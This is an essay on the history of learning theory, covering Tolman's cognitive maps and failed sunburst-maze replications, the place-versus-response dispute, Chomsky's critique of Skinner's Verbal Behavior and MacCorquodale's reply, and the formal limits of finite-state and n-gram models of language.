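In the 1948 article, Tolman filled some of this gap by distinguishing two sorts of map. A *strip map* connects the animal's position to the goal by a single simple path. In the town example, it is little more than one column of the resident's list. A *comprehensive map* covers a wider part of the surroundings, so it still works if the animal starts from somewhere else or finds the usual route closed. Rats with either kind of map run the same way as long as nothing changes.

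Tolman's collaborator Benbow Ritchie tested how wide the maps were. Over seven days and twenty trials, he trained 50 rats to cross the table to one arm of a T, half to the left and half to the right. He then blocked the old alley, added a fan of new paths, and turned the table and starting path 180 degrees, so the rats started from the opposite side of the room. Within seven minutes, 42 of them chose a path and ran to the end of it. They tended to choose paths that headed straight for the side of the room where they had been fed, rather than those that pointed at the exact spot.

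Tolman described these maps as accurate about the side of the room but not the exact position of the goal. This may well be true, but the theory credits a rat that takes the direct path with a comprehensive map and a rat that misses with a narrower one. Unless we can determine the map's width from something other than the rat's choice, "map" fits whatever the rat does and the explanation is empty. Tolman saw the need for independent conditions and proposed that maps become narrow through brain damage, too few cues in the surroundings, too many repetitions of one route, or too much hunger or frustration. Experimenters can vary all of these, and some matter in the dispute over place and response below.

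### The light behind the food

The rats in the sunburst experiment had learned to find food by running toward a light, and critics soon suggested that they may have just done the same thing in the test. Delmore considers this the obvious explanation and notes that many accounts that present the experiment as proof of mental maps don't mention the light.

Tolman and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They agreed that the light helped the rats, but as a landmark the rats used to work out where they were in the room. During training, a rat on the last path faced the light head-on, and on path 6 the light was 50 degrees to one side. If rats had treated those two views as similar enough, they should also have taken path 5, with the light at 40 degrees, and path 7, with the light at 60, but only five rats took either.

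According to Kim's *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* (2022), Gentry, Brown and Kaplan argued in 1947 that choices based on a map should also cluster around path 6, since paths 5 and 7 lead close to the food too and all the paths look alike. The sharp peak at path 6 therefore counts against both explanations. Either the rats could distinguish path 6 very precisely from its near-identical neighbors, or the peak was partly due to chance.

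Unlike some of the replies on latent learning, the light hypothesis uses every term in its ordinary meaning and clearly predicts that if the experimenter moves the light, the rats' choices will move with it. Gentry and colleagues moved the light to the end of path 14 for the test, and their rats still favored the paths next to the blocked alley. Birch and Korn's rats did the same in 1958, but after twenty more training trials, all of those that made a final choice went to the side where the light now was.

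People seem to use the light more readily. Wilson and Wilson (2018) built a virtual copy of the maze and tested 20 participants in each condition. With the light in its usual place, 4 took path 6, more than any other path. With even lighting, only 1 did, and 7 took the two paths beside the old route. When the light was moved to the other side, 3 took the path it now marked. A later virtual version, *Evidence for flexible navigation strategies during spatial learning involving path choices*, also found that people either followed the route they had learned or headed for the light.

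The light may therefore explain some short cuts, but it's hard to say whether it explains the choices of the 19 rats in 1946, because rats with a similar amount of training mostly ignored the light in later experiments.

### Attempts to repeat the short cut

A larger problem is that other laboratories could rarely get rats to take the short cut. Gentry and colleagues copied the apparatus and procedure in 1947, except that all eighteen paths were full length. None of their rats took path 6, the short cut, while 37.5 percent took path 9 or 10. Nine extra training trials should have helped if Tolman was right, but again no rat took path 6, and 30 percent took path 9 or 10. In 1948 Gentry, Brown and Lee trained 80 rats in a maze with eight choice points until they averaged about one error for every three runs. In the test, 52.5 percent chose one of the two paths beside the blocked route, although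 these led away from the food, and only 5 percent chose the path toward it.

Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, collected 13 published studies with 47 experiments on rats, squirrel monkeys and humans, including the original. They sorted each experiment by the kind of path that subjects chose most often, provided it was above chance:

| Most frequent choice | Share of experiments (%) |
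|---|---|
| Path next to the trained route | 32 |
| No clear preference | 26 |
| The short cut | 17 |
| Some other, unremarkable path | 13 |
| Toward or away from a light or similar cue | 6 |
| An outermost path | 6 |

The 17 percent figure overstates the evidence. One of the positive results came from four blind rats, the same researcher failed to replicate another, and those in humans were mostly due to the light. None of the six studies in the twenty years after 1946 found the effect.

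Nobody knows why Tolman's rats behaved differently from those in later studies. They came from strains that Robert Tryon had bred for good or bad performance in mazes, and they had just spent 18 days in another maze. Eight of them first chose one of the short left-hand paths, and the experimenters counted a later choice instead. Rats in a related experiment by Ritchie oriented themselves by their home cages, which stood in the testing room, and the 1946 paper does not mention where its own rats' cages were. Duvelle and Grieves find that none of these features explains the discrepancy, since rats in later studies with the same features still did not take the short cut.

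Kim thinks the rats in this maze learned responses more than places, and there is good evidence for that view. In 1967 Young and colleagues noticed that the original route had two right turns and one left, so the rats might have acquired a tendency to turn right. They blocked the view from the maze, and their rats still preferred the paths on the side of the food. When they added a left turn to make the numbers equal, the preference disappeared. This confirmed a new prediction from a stimulus-response account, with "response" used in its strict sense.

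Rats' preference for paths next to the old route does not clearly support stimulus-response theory. They could be choosing the nearest available version of a learned movement, but Gentry and colleagues found that rats with no training on the route also favored those paths, so the shape of the apparatus attracts them to some extent. In the 1950s and 1960s, then, neither stimulus-response theory nor Tolman's theory predicted what most rats would do in a sunburst maze. Textbooks use the experiment to show stimulus-response theory failing on untrained behavior, but it is weak evidence of that failure.

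Other animals may do better. Kim cites a 2020 study in which fruit bats flew home along routes that seem to have been new to them, although it's hard to rule out every landmark they might have used.

### Place learning and response learning

Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish published a second test, also in 1946, which became the main focus of the dispute. Their maze was shaped like a plus sign, and the rats started from either the north or the south arm. In the place version, the food was always in the same arm, say the east, so the rat had to turn left from the north and right from the south. In the response version, the food moved so that the same turn always led to it. Rats learned the place version much faster, and Tolman's group concluded that going to a place is simpler and more primitive for a rat than making a particular turn.

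Other laboratories often found the reverse. Blodgett and McCutchan, for example, trained rats to start from the north and turn right to find food in the west arm, then started them from the south. A rat that turned right again, into the east arm, had learned a response, while one that turned left, into the west arm, had learned a place.

After about a decade of conflicting results, the argument ended with neither side winning. In 1957 Frank Restle argued that whether rats learn places or responses depends on the cues the room and maze provide, not on the rats' nature. Goodman's review supports this view. Training, the visual surroundings and emotional arousal all affect which kind of learning controls behavior. Place learning relies mainly on the hippocampus, and response learning on the dorsolateral striatum.

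Mark Packard and James McGaugh showed this in 1996. They trained rats on the version with a choice and tested them after one week and again after two. At the first test most of the rats went to the learned place, and at the second most repeated the learned turn. But when the experimenters temporarily inactivated part of the striatum before the second test, the rats went to the place again, so the place learning had survived although behavior no longer showed it.

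A theory that allows both kinds of learning isn't empty if psychologists can tell in advance which kind a rat will use. Here they could predict it from the length of training, and then reverse it by inactivating a known brain region. The result also supports Tolman's suggestion that too much repetition narrows the information an animal uses. Stimulus-response theory still explains some learning, but not all, since well-practised turns do become habits much as Hull described. A rat that goes to the right place from a new start may be heading for a landmark near the food, so place learning doesn't prove that the animal has a comprehensive map.

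### Guthrie's objection

Guthrie objected that Tolman's theory didn't explain what a rat with a map would do. In *The Psychology of Learning* (1935), he complained that signs in the theory lead the rat to realize, judge or form hypotheses, but never to act. In his view, the rat is "left buried in thought", and the theory doesn't explain how it gets to the food.

The objection holds for a map on its own, since a street plan doesn't show where anyone will walk. Predicting movement also requires a goal and a rule for getting there using the map, such as the route-finding rule in the town example. The 1946 paper came close to providing such a rule, because it treated behavior as appropriate to the extent that it approaches the shortest straight line to the goal. But that rule fails for Ritchie's rats, which headed for the right side of the room, and for most rats in later sunburst mazes.

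Guthrie's own theory was much more definite. He held that an animal in a given situation tends to repeat whatever it last did there. This rule is often wrong, but it gives a specific prediction of what the rat will do. Hull also wanted precise predictions. He and Spence defined each stimulus and response strictly and, according to *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* (2024), hoped to calculate the exact probability of every response on every trial.

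In 1954, Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl criticized both sides. Delmore quotes their verdict that Tolman's experiments were "embarrassments" for stimulus-response theorists, but that his maps were metaphors he used to cover gaps in his theory. In 1955 Tolman published *Principles of Performance*, an attempt to state how needs and expectations combine to produce action, but he never produced a theory as explicit as Hull's.

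A critic can show that an explanation fails without having a better one. Later versions of Tolman's cognitive map idea, including those researchers now use to test language models, had to specify what the map contains and how a system uses it.

### Was Tolman still a behaviorist?

Delmore gives several reasons to doubt that Tolman's 1948 article announced a break with behaviorism. The article began as a talk to a general audience at an event honoring Tolman's career, an unlikely occasion for founding a new psychology. In his remaining twelve years, Tolman hardly mentioned cognitive maps again and continued to work on his theory of expectancies. In 1949 he gave the label "cognitive map" to a diagram about frustrated sexual desire and hostility to outsiders, which had nothing to do with navigation. On Delmore's reading, the map was the psychologist's tool for laying out the causes of behavior,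 and Tolman was arguing against the kind of behaviorism that reduced psychology to nerves and muscles.

The 1946 paper fits this reading well, although Delmore's case doesn't rest on it. Its definition of "expects" mentions only hunger, training, paths and running. But the 1948 article also says that something like a map "gets established in the rat's brain", which is hard to read as a remark about a diagram. David Carroll's 2017 biography takes Tolman to have meant real, unobserved processes. *Ambivalent Tolman* (2026) takes a position in between, arguing that it is anachronistic to read modern cognitive psychology into his early terms, but that his ambiguous prose and changes of position encouraged the mistake.

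Delmore seems right that there was no public break. Tolman's beliefs about what went on inside the rat are less certain, and he may not have had a settled view. In 1959, the year he died, he called his concepts "merely an aid to thinking" and said that all anyone really sees are the conditions an experimenter varies and the behavior that follows.

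## Chomsky's dilemma for Skinner: terms too narrow or terms that fit anything

In 1959, Chomsky published a review of Skinner's book *Verbal Behavior*. He asked whether terms that Skinner had defined for rats pressing bars still meant anything when Skinner applied them to people talking. Chomsky ran no experiments, whereas the disputes over Tolman's mazes had been about what rats did when something changed.

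*On Chomsky's Appraisal of Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (Palmer, 2006) traces Skinner's 1957 book to 1934, when the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead challenged him to explain remarks about things that are plainly absent, such as "No black scorpion is falling upon this table." Skinner began an outline that night and worked on it intermittently for more than twenty years. He had experimental results on speech, including how people learn strings of nonsense syllables, but he left them out because he could not find experiments for most of his analysis. He presented the book as an interpretation of everyday speech, based on principles established in experiments on simpler behavior.

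### Skinner's verbal operants

Skinner sorted speech by its causes rather than its grammatical form. His unit was the *verbal operant*, a class of responses that have a recognizable form and depend on the same controlling variables.

| Verbal operant | What controls the response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mand | A need or threat, together with the consequence that usually follows the response | "Pass the salt" |
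| Tact | An object or event, or one of its properties | "Red", said of a red chair |
| Echoic | Speech just heard, which the speaker imitates | Repeating a new word |
| Textual | Written words | Reading aloud |
| Intraverbal | Other words, without imitation | "Paris", in reply to "the capital of France" |
| Autoclitic | The speaker's own other verbal behavior | "I recall", "not", "all", the order of words |

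The same word can be more than one kind of operant. A thirsty man who says "water" to a waiter utters a mand, but if he says it while pointing at a puddle, he utters a tact. To tell which it is, one has to know what made him say it, and much of the dispute is about how anyone could find that out.

### A simple function from history to speech

Chomsky did not object to Skinner's interest in what goes into a speaker and what comes out. Without direct evidence about the nervous system, a psychologist has nothing else to work from. Call the speaker's present stimulation $S$, the history of reinforcement $H$ and the response $R$. The task is to find a function $f$ such that

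$$R = f(S, H).$$

Chomsky thought nobody could object to this, since it only states the problem. He was most surprised by "the particularly simple nature of the function" that Skinner claimed to have found. On Chomsky's reading, Skinner held that a few principles from work with rats and pigeons were enough to explain speech, and that the speaker's contribution was trivial. Chomsky expected the function $f$ to depend heavily on how the speaker's mind is organized, which would reflect genes and maturation as well as experience.

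In the town example, the list of habits and the map with its route-finding rule are both functions from a location and a goal to the next turn. So we can agree that behavior depends on circumstances without knowing which kind of function produces it.

### Two ways to define a stimulus

A psychologist looking for laws of behavior first has to decide what counts as a stimulus and a response. On a broad definition, any physical event that an animal could react to is a stimulus, and anything the animal does is a response. Nobody has shown that behavior in this sense follows laws, because attention and whim seem to influence so much of it. On a narrow definition, events count as stimuli and responses only if experiments show a lawful relation between them. Behavior is then lawful by definition, but most of what the animal does no longer counts as behavior. Skinner adopted the narrow definition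 in *The Behavior of Organisms* (1938).

Chomsky thought either choice was respectable, but he complained that Skinner made neither consistently. Skinner used his experiments to show that his system was scientific, and loose analogies with those experiments to show how much it covered. Chomsky went through Skinner's terms to try to show that if readers take them in their laboratory sense, the book covers almost no speech, and if they take them loosely, it is "no more scientific than the traditional approaches" and usually less careful.

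### "Dutch" and "Moscow"

Skinner held that when a person looks at a painting and says "Dutch", extremely subtle properties of the painting control the response. Chomsky asked what Skinner would have said if the person had replied "Clashes with the wallpaper", "Hanging too low" or "Remember our camping trip last summer?" Skinner would have had to name a different property for each reply. Likewise, on this account, if someone looks at a red chair and says "red", the stimulus is redness, and if they say "chair", the stimulus is whatever makes it a chair.

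In the rat's box, the experimenter decides when the light flashes and can name the stimulus beforehand. With the painting, the theorist learns what the stimulus was only by hearing the reply. This makes the explanation empty in the sense used in the town example, because no reply could conflict with it.

Skinner's treatment of metaphor has the same weakness. He used the term "extension" for verbal responses that occur under novel conditions (B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014). He explained "Juliet is the sun" by saying that Juliet and the sun share properties, at least in their effect on the speaker. But any two things share indefinitely many properties, so this would explain a comparison between Juliet and anything else just as well.

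Chomsky's next example shows a different fault in Skinner's account. Skinner described a proper noun as a response under the control of a specific person or thing, but Chomsky had often said "Moscow" and "Eisenhower" without either ever having stimulated him. Skinner elsewhere described an envoy who reports on events abroad after returning home as being under "remote stimulus control". The theorist can name the controlling object in advance, so the explanation isn't empty, but it stretches the term "stimulus". A stimulus was supposed to act on the organism, and Moscow has not acted on Chomsky in the way a light acts on a rat.

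Skinner's own categories allow a better answer to the Moscow case. Someone who has never been to Moscow learned the word from other words, and says it in reply to "the capital of Russia" or a question about the news. The word is then an intraverbal, a response to other words, so the distant city doesn't have to act as a stimulus. But this answer requires giving up Skinner's account of proper nouns and relying on intraverbals to explain a great deal.

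Chomsky thought they could not. Practice might explain why a student answers "Paris" to "the capital of France", but not why the student makes a sensible guess when first asked for the chief target of the German blitzkrieg. The literal reading also implies that if "four" is just a conditioned reply to "two plus two", a child who can count to 100 should learn an arbitrary ten-by-ten table of numbers as easily as the multiplication table, which hardly anyone would expect.

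### Response strength

Skinner had measured *response strength* in rats during extinction. In *Verbal Behavior* he defined it as the probability that a speaker will produce a response. His evidence for it included loudness, pitch, speed, immediate repetition and, with reservations, overall frequency.

These measures can conflict. Skinner remarked that if someone exclaims "Beautiful!" at a prized painting, the owner will notice the speed and energy of the response. Chomsky pointed out that the owner may be just as pleased by someone who looks silently for a while and then murmurs "beautiful," which is a very weak response by Skinner's measures. Skinner also described confirming a scientific statement as finding further variables that increase its probability. Chomsky wrote that, taken literally, this means one could confirm a theory by pointing machine guns at crowds and ordering them to shout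 it.

Chomsky concluded that Skinner was using "probability" in place of everyday words such as "belief" and "interest". The term is stretched when applied to science, because people have good reason to accept a well-supported theory but need not state it often or loudly. It can also become empty, because when measures of response strength conflict, a theorist who chooses among them afterwards can always find one that fits what happened.

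### The law of effect as a tautology

Skinner's central principle is the *law of effect*, which he called the law of conditioning. If a reinforcing stimulus follows a response, the strength of the response increases. Since he identified reinforcers by that same increase, the law amounts to this:

> If a stimulus that increases the strength of a response follows the response, the strength of the response increases.

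This is true whatever animals do, which is why Chomsky called the law a tautology. He was not the first to notice.

Skinner argued that his definition was not circular, because experiments show which stimuli produce the change and which do not. He was right about that. Experiments showed that food pellets make hungry rats press bars more often, and they could have shown otherwise. Chomsky himself called the definition perfectly appropriate for studying *schedules of reinforcement*, the patterns in which rewards arrive, such as a pellet for every tenth press. The charge of tautology applies only when someone uses the general law to explain why a response became more frequent.

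A standard way to give the law some content is to identify a reinforcer in one situation and use it to predict behavior in another. If stickers make a child tidy up more often, the theorist predicts that they will also make the child say "please" more often. This prediction could be false, so it is worth testing. But the method requires a statement of when a reinforcer in one situation will work in another. Chomsky noted that such a statement would be hard to formulate, and that the same event may be reinforcing, punishing or unnoticed, depending on the arrangement.

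In the laboratory, a reinforcer was an event that reached the animal in a definite time relation to a stimulus or response. Skinner used the term more loosely for ordinary speech. In his examples, a child alone in the nursery reinforces himself automatically by making sounds he has heard from others. A writer is reinforced by readers who may live centuries after his death, and people are reinforced by "hearing" their names when nobody has mentioned them. Chomsky thought "X is reinforced by Y" had become another way to say that X wants Y, likes it or wishes it were so.

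These examples stretch the term so far that they make one of Skinner's main claims empty, that speech depends on reinforcement both to develop and to persist. Chomsky imagined a child who watches an adult use a comb and then tries it himself without instruction. One can always say that the child found it reinforcing to comb his hair, or to behave like the adult. Every piece of behavior has some accompanying circumstances, Chomsky wrote, and "whatever they are, we can call them reinforcement."

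If psychologists do identify reinforcement independently, the claim has content again, but Chomsky thought it was then false. He cited latent learning in Blodgett's rats and imprinting, in which young birds come to follow a moving object they were exposed to early in life, without any observable reward. A young child of immigrants may learn to speak a new language fluently from other children in the street, while the parents struggle despite high motivation and practice. Chomsky still thought reinforcement undoubtedly played a significant role in language, but he rejected the view that slow and careful shaping by adults was necessary.

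### Asking for the salt

Skinner said that deprivation or a threat controls a mand. For a rat, deprivation is the number of hours since it last ate or drank. Chomsky observed that, by that measure, a person at a dinner table is deprived of countless things at once, since he has gone some time without salt, music, chess and everything else. Elapsed time therefore doesn't explain why he asks for salt in particular. The only reason to call him salt-deprived is that he asked for salt, and on that basis the explanation would fit any request.

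Applying "deprivation" to requests such as "Give me the book" and "Let me fix it" also stretches the term. Nobody has a measure of book-deprivation, and "X is deprived of Y" seems here to mean that X wants Y. The laboratory meaning would also give wrong answers, because the strength of a desire does not always match the length of deprivation. The psychologist Donald Hebb had pointed to salted nuts as an example.

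Skinner also distinguished requests from commands by the listener's motive. In a request, the listener is independently motivated to help, while in a command, the listener complies to reduce a threat. Chomsky replied that an order is still an order when the listener ignores it, and "please pass the salt" is still a request when nobody at the table wants to pass it. This objection succeeds if Skinner meant to capture what the English words mean. It matters less if he was introducing a new classification, but he claimed that his analysis explained the traditional one.

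Some of Chomsky's other criticisms were unfair. He wrote that, on Skinner's account, nobody could respond properly to "Your money or your life" without a history of being killed. But Skinner's account also allowed for events that had preceded an injury, and most people have met lesser threats of that kind. How a person gets from a childhood threat to the right response to an armed robber still needs explaining.

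### MacCorquodale's defense

Skinner did not answer the review. In a lecture in the supplements to the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Verbal Behavior*, he recalled receiving a 55-page typescript of it from someone he had never heard of. He read half a dozen pages, decided that it missed the point of his book, and stopped reading.

The fullest defense of Skinner came from Kenneth MacCorquodale, who had earlier joined Meehl in criticizing both Hull's side and Tolman's. Palmer, a psychologist in Skinner's tradition, reports that the journal *Language*, which had published Chomsky's review, rejected MacCorquodale's manuscript. It appeared in a behavioral journal in 1970 and had almost no readers outside the field. *Verbal Behavior* also lost ground for reasons unrelated to Skinner's or Chomsky's arguments. *Skinner and Chomsky thirty years later* (1990) attributes its decline partly to intellectual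 taste, the legacy of the 1960s and the way linguists saw their own discipline.

MacCorquodale's main reply was that Skinner's book offers a hypothesis. He agreed that nobody had tested it on ordinary speech, but said an untested hypothesis may still be true. He saw no reason to suppose that different laws apply outside the laboratory, and he argued that scientists should assume laboratory principles are general until they find a case where those principles are inadequate.

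Many of Skinner's applications of his terms are hypotheses, and some could be right, which is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that Chomsky proved Skinner's claims false. But a hypothesis must rule something out. "This person said 'Dutch' because of some subtle property of the painting" rules out nothing until somebody says which property. Chomsky made this point in a 1973 footnote, which Palmer reprints in full. He wrote that he had set out to show that Skinner's claims were either false when taken literally or vacuous, not to disprove Skinner, and that MacCorquodale had defended the claims by reading them vacuously.

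MacCorquodale's presumption of generality is also too strong, because the principles needed amendment even for animals. Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals commercially with Skinner's methods, found that a species' typical ways of getting food sometimes interfered with trained behavior. Palmer replies that they trained more than 15,000 animals from over 140 species, and that behavior analysts easily explained the surprising cases with a wider generalization. The Brelands' record is good evidence for the methods, but the need for a wider generalization shows that the original principles did not hold everywhere. We therefore need evidence about speech to tell whether they extend to it. Under Fitzpatrick's evidentialism, neither side gets the benefit of the doubt.

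MacCorquodale also complained that Chomsky had attacked a mixture of theories. Chomsky spent six pages of the review on the theory that reinforcement works by reducing drives such as hunger, though he mentioned in passing that Skinner rejected it. In 1967 he explained that he had meant the review as a more general critique of behaviorist ideas. Palmer finds it odd that Chomsky didn't say so in the review, but he partly did, by citing other behaviorists who thought careful training by adults was necessary. MacCorquodale was right that the experiments in which rats and monkeys learned without food were evidence against other people's theories. Chomsky agreed that no such result could count against Skinner, but he said this was because Skinner's "reinforcement" had no definite meaning, which is the side of the dilemma where the terms fit anything.

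### Several causes at once

MacCorquodale's best argument about the examples above concerned *multiple causation*. Skinner repeatedly wrote that several variables act together to produce a remark, but Chomsky wrote as though each one had to be enough by itself. The painting doesn't have to determine the reply alone, because the listener, the preceding conversation and the speaker's education also affect it.

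An invented example shows how this could make the account testable. Suppose an investigator can score the strength of two replies, and each score is the sum of the contributions of different causes.

| Situation | "Dutch" | "Clashes with the wallpaper" |
|---|---|---|
| The painting alone | 2 | 1 |
| The painting, and a friend asks which school it belongs to | 5 | 1 |
| The painting, and the speaker is holding a wallpaper sample | 2 | 4 |
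| The painting, the question and the sample | 5 | 4 |

The investigator measures the first three rows. The question adds 3 to "Dutch", and the sample adds 3 to the remark about wallpaper. The fourth row is then a prediction that "Dutch" will narrowly win when the question and the sample are both present. If the wallpaper remark wins easily, something is wrong with the theory. The investigator identifies all the stimuli before the speaker says anything, so Chomsky's complaint about "Dutch" no longer applies.

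Without the measurements, multiple causation makes the problem worse, because a theorist who can add a cause for each surprising reply has more ways to fit any outcome than one who is limited to the painting. Skinner left his experiments out of his book, so it contains no such measurements. MacCorquodale showed that Skinner's approach need not be empty, but Chomsky's objection still holds against the explanations in the book.

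### Does a psychologist need to know what is inside?

Chomsky wrote that predicting the behavior of a complex organism would naturally require knowing its internal structure. MacCorquodale replied that we predict complex behavior all the time without knowing it, and that knowing how that structure works would not make the laws of behavior any truer. He was right that the laws could be stated without this knowledge, just as a complete list of the town resident's turns predicts her ordinary walks without describing what is in her head.

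But the list is long, and a speaker's list would be far longer. If internal organization makes the relation between history and speech complicated, someone who refuses to describe that organization has to put the complications somewhere else. Skinner's function looks simple partly because the difficult part is left to case-by-case decisions about what counts as the stimulus and the reinforcer. So pointing out that behavior can be predicted from outside doesn't answer Chomsky's surprise at how simple the function is.

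The two sides also disagreed about what they were studying. In an interview published as *The Case Against B. F. Skinner 45 years Later* (Virués-Ortega, 2006), Chomsky said that behavior is only evidence, and that the subject is a person's underlying capacity. Behavior analysts regard behavior as a subject in its own right. An explanation of what makes a child ask for a toy this afternoon need not conflict with an account of what the child knows about English. They conflict when Skinner claims that the history of reinforcement explains nearly everything about speech.

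### The hobby and the joke

Chomsky assumed that when Skinner called a hobby "reinforcing", he meant that people enjoy it, not that the behavior leading to it would become more probable. In a note that Palmer quotes, Skinner wrote of the second meaning, "That is precisely what I did claim." Palmer concludes that Skinner intended the laboratory sense throughout and that Chomsky was wrong to call the usage metaphorical.

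The note makes clear what Skinner meant, at least about hobbies. It also commits him to the literal reading, which requires evidence in each example that some identifiable event made some identifiable behavior more frequent.

For some speech, that evidence seems within reach. Palmer's example is a person who tells a joke and gets a hearty laugh. The laughter could still be a reinforcer even if the person doesn't repeat the joke at once to the same people, since they have now heard it and a second telling is likely to fall flat. Instead, the person should become more likely to tell the joke to new audiences in similar circumstances. This account uses "reinforcement" in its ordinary technical sense, and one could test it by comparing jokes that got laughs with jokes that didn't. It does not extend easily to the writer whose readers are not yet born.

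Palmer also compares Skinner with Newton. Outside the laboratory, Newton's laws look false if one considers only the most obvious force, yet nobody concludes that physicists use "force" metaphorically. The comparison helps explain why a single counterexample need not refute Skinner. But when a feather falls slowly, a physicist can measure air resistance separately and calculate the result. The extra variables that Skinner appeals to, such as a speaker's private stimuli, often cannot be measured independently. Palmer partly grants this, attributing it to the complexity of people and to ethical limits on experiments, and he thinks rival theories face the same limits.

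He is right about the machine guns. In the passage Chomsky ridiculed, Skinner made the confirmation of a statement depend on, among other things, how reliable the speakers are and what kinds of evidence they offer, so shouting crowds would not confirm anything. But defending the passage this way means giving up loudness and repetition as measures of strength in this case, and behavior analysts have not settled what should replace them. According to *On the “Strength” of Behavior* (2020), the field is divided over whether it needs the notion of response strength, and many critics of the notion object that it fails to predict or explain behavior. Palmer is among those who defend it.

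### Experiments on verbal operants

Chomsky admitted in a footnote that a literal use of Skinner's ideas had produced some results on speech. In several dozen experiments, an experimenter said "good" or "right" whenever a subject gave a certain kind of response, such as a plural noun. In most of the experiments, the subject began to give more of these responses, usually without noticing. Chomsky doubted that this revealed much about normal conversation. But the terms "stimulus", "response" and "reinforcer" all kept their laboratory meanings, so the literal reading covers at least these experiments.

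Later researchers found a way to study requests without inferring deprivation from the request itself. They teach a learner a task that requires a certain object, then leave the object out. This creates a need that the experimenter knows about before the learner says anything. In this work, learners who could already name an object still had to learn to ask for it, which supports Skinner's decision to treat a mand and a tact as different even when the word is the same. Chomsky's objection still applies to ordinary requests at dinner, because nobody has arranged the need there.

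Basic research of this kind has been scarce. *A Modern Collaborative Behavior Analytic Approach to Incidental Naming* (2024) notes that the book led to far less of it than Skinner's work with animals did, but credits the book with generating methods for teaching language to young children, particularly those with developmental delays. These methods are a practical success for the behavioral approach, though Palmer acknowledges that it is uncertain whether Skinner's analysis of speech gives them any advantage over other behavioral methods. Their success shows that reinforcement can help teach language, but most children could still learn it in some other way. *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* (2017) also concedes that Skinner overstated his case, but objects to textbooks that treat Chomsky as the outright winner.

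Some recent work is about behavior that nobody trained. *Differential effect of training impure tacts versus pure tacts plus intraverbal* (2024) compares two ways of teaching people to name things by how well each leads to new verbal operants. A pure tact is a response to an object alone, while an impure one also depends on something else, such as the question "What is this?" If practice with some operants reliably produces others, behavior analysts can try to predict which ones will appear. Chomsky had asked for much more, because speakers constantly produce and understand sentences that are new to them, and he thought that calling this "generalization" did not explain it.

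## New sentences and the formal limits of stimulus-response chains

Adults reading a newspaper regularly understand sentences unlike any they have read before, and they notice the misprints. A behaviorist could say that the reader's habits generalize from old sentences to new ones, much as a pigeon trained to peck at a green light also pecks at a yellowish one. In his review, Chomsky objected that calling this "stimulus generalization" only renames the mystery.

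The term does explain something about pigeons, because an experimenter can rank lights by wavelength before the test. In 1956 Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish trained pigeons to peck at a key lit with one color, then showed them other colors. The birds pecked less the further a wavelength was from the trained one, and the test could have come out differently. A theorist who wants to explain new sentences in this way also needs a measure of similarity, fixed before anyone knows which sentences people will accept. Without one, the theorist can call every accepted sentence similar enough and every rejected one too different, so the explanation is as empty as the account of "Dutch".

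Shared words fail as a measure of similarity between sentences, because "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is English and "furiously sleep ideas green colorless", which has the same words, is not. A shared frame, meaning the endings and small words left after removing the main words, also fails. Skinner thought of a sentence as key words set on such a frame. But "furiously sleep ideas green colorless" has the same frame as "friendly young dogs seem harmless", with "-ly" on the first word, "-s" on the third and "-less" on the last. "Sheep provide wool" has no visible frame, yet no other order of its words is English.

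Chomsky concluded that new sentences are not similar to familiar ones in any *simple* sense. His examples support this for similarity based on shared words or frames, but they don't rule out a complicated measure. His own proposal, that people check a new sentence against a grammar they have internalized, could supply one by counting two sentences as alike if the same rules produced them. The proposal also raised the mathematical question of what kind of mechanism could do the checking.

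### What a chain of words can remember

In the simplest stimulus-response picture of speech, each word is a response that also acts as the stimulus for the next word. The psychologist Karl Lashley, whom Chomsky cited with approval, had argued that this process alone can't explain how people speak. Such a chain is a *finite-state* device. It is always in one of a fixed number of states, and each time it produces a word it moves to another state or stays in the same one. The current state is its only record of the past. An *n-gram model* is a special case whose state is the last $n-1$ words, which means one word for a bigram model and two for a trigram model.

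The trouble for such devices is that English sentences nest. "If" calls for "then", "either" calls for "or", and one pair can sit inside the other:

> If either Anna sings or Ben dances, then the party will go well.

After "if either", a speaker must later say "or" and then "then". After "either if", the order is reversed. English grammar seems to put no limit on how deep this nesting can go, and with $n$ openings of two kinds there are $2^n$ possible sequences, each requiring a different series of endings.

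Suppose a device has ten states. There are 16 sequences of four openings, so at least two of them must leave the device in the same state. It then allows the same endings after both, so it must either allow a wrong ending after one or forbid a right ending after the other. Any fixed number of states fails in this way once there are enough openings. A device with a thousand states fails at ten openings, since $2^{10}$ is 1,024.

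In 1956 Chomsky's *Three Models for the Description of Language* concluded that no finite-state process can serve as a grammar of English, and that n-gram models come no closer to the output of an English grammar as $n$ increases. *On the Limits of Finite-State Description*, an MIT progress report from the same year, states that grammars that build sentences out of nested phrases can describe every language that a finite-state device can, and some that it cannot.

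The conclusion depends on unlimited nesting, which nobody has ever heard. Most listeners can't follow "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died", which is only three clauses deep. Kornai argues in *Natural Languages and the Chomsky Hierarchy* that finite-state devices can generate the sentences of natural languages. One of his three arguments rests on parsimony and another on a well-known mathematical model of neurons. Someone who wants to predict what people say can accept this, but someone who, like Chomsky, studies a speaker's underlying capacity will answer that the limit on nesting comes from memory, just as a person who can multiply only small numbers in their head still knows how to multiply.

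Kornai's position gives little support to n-gram models, though, because he also argues that natural languages are not "locally testable". This means one can't tell whether a string is a sentence just by checking which short runs of words it contains.

Limiting the depth of nesting also brings back the problem of an overly long theory. A finite-state device needs $2^{21}-1$ states, about 2.1 million, to keep track of up to 20 unclosed openings of two kinds, whereas the rule "close the pair you opened last" covers every depth. Like the town resident's list, the table of states can be correct but much longer than necessary.

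### Counting the contexts

In 1963 the psychologist George Miller and Chomsky asked how much a child would have to learn if knowledge of a language consisted of separate probabilities for each word in each context. The number of contexts grows very fast. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, it is:

| Words of context | Possible contexts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 2.5 billion |
| 3 | about $1.3 \times 10^{14}$ |
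| 4 | about $6 \times 10^{18}$ |

A child who hears ten million words a year has heard 100 million by the age of ten. Even if no four-word sequence were repeated, the child would have heard about one in 60 billion possible four-word contexts. Four words of context are also often too few. In "The people who rented the house next to ours last summer are back", the word "are" agrees with "people", ten words earlier.

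Miller and Chomsky assumed a much smaller number, a billion probabilities that a child must learn in a childhood of 100 million seconds, or about three years. The child would still have to learn ten every second, which they thought nobody could seriously propose.

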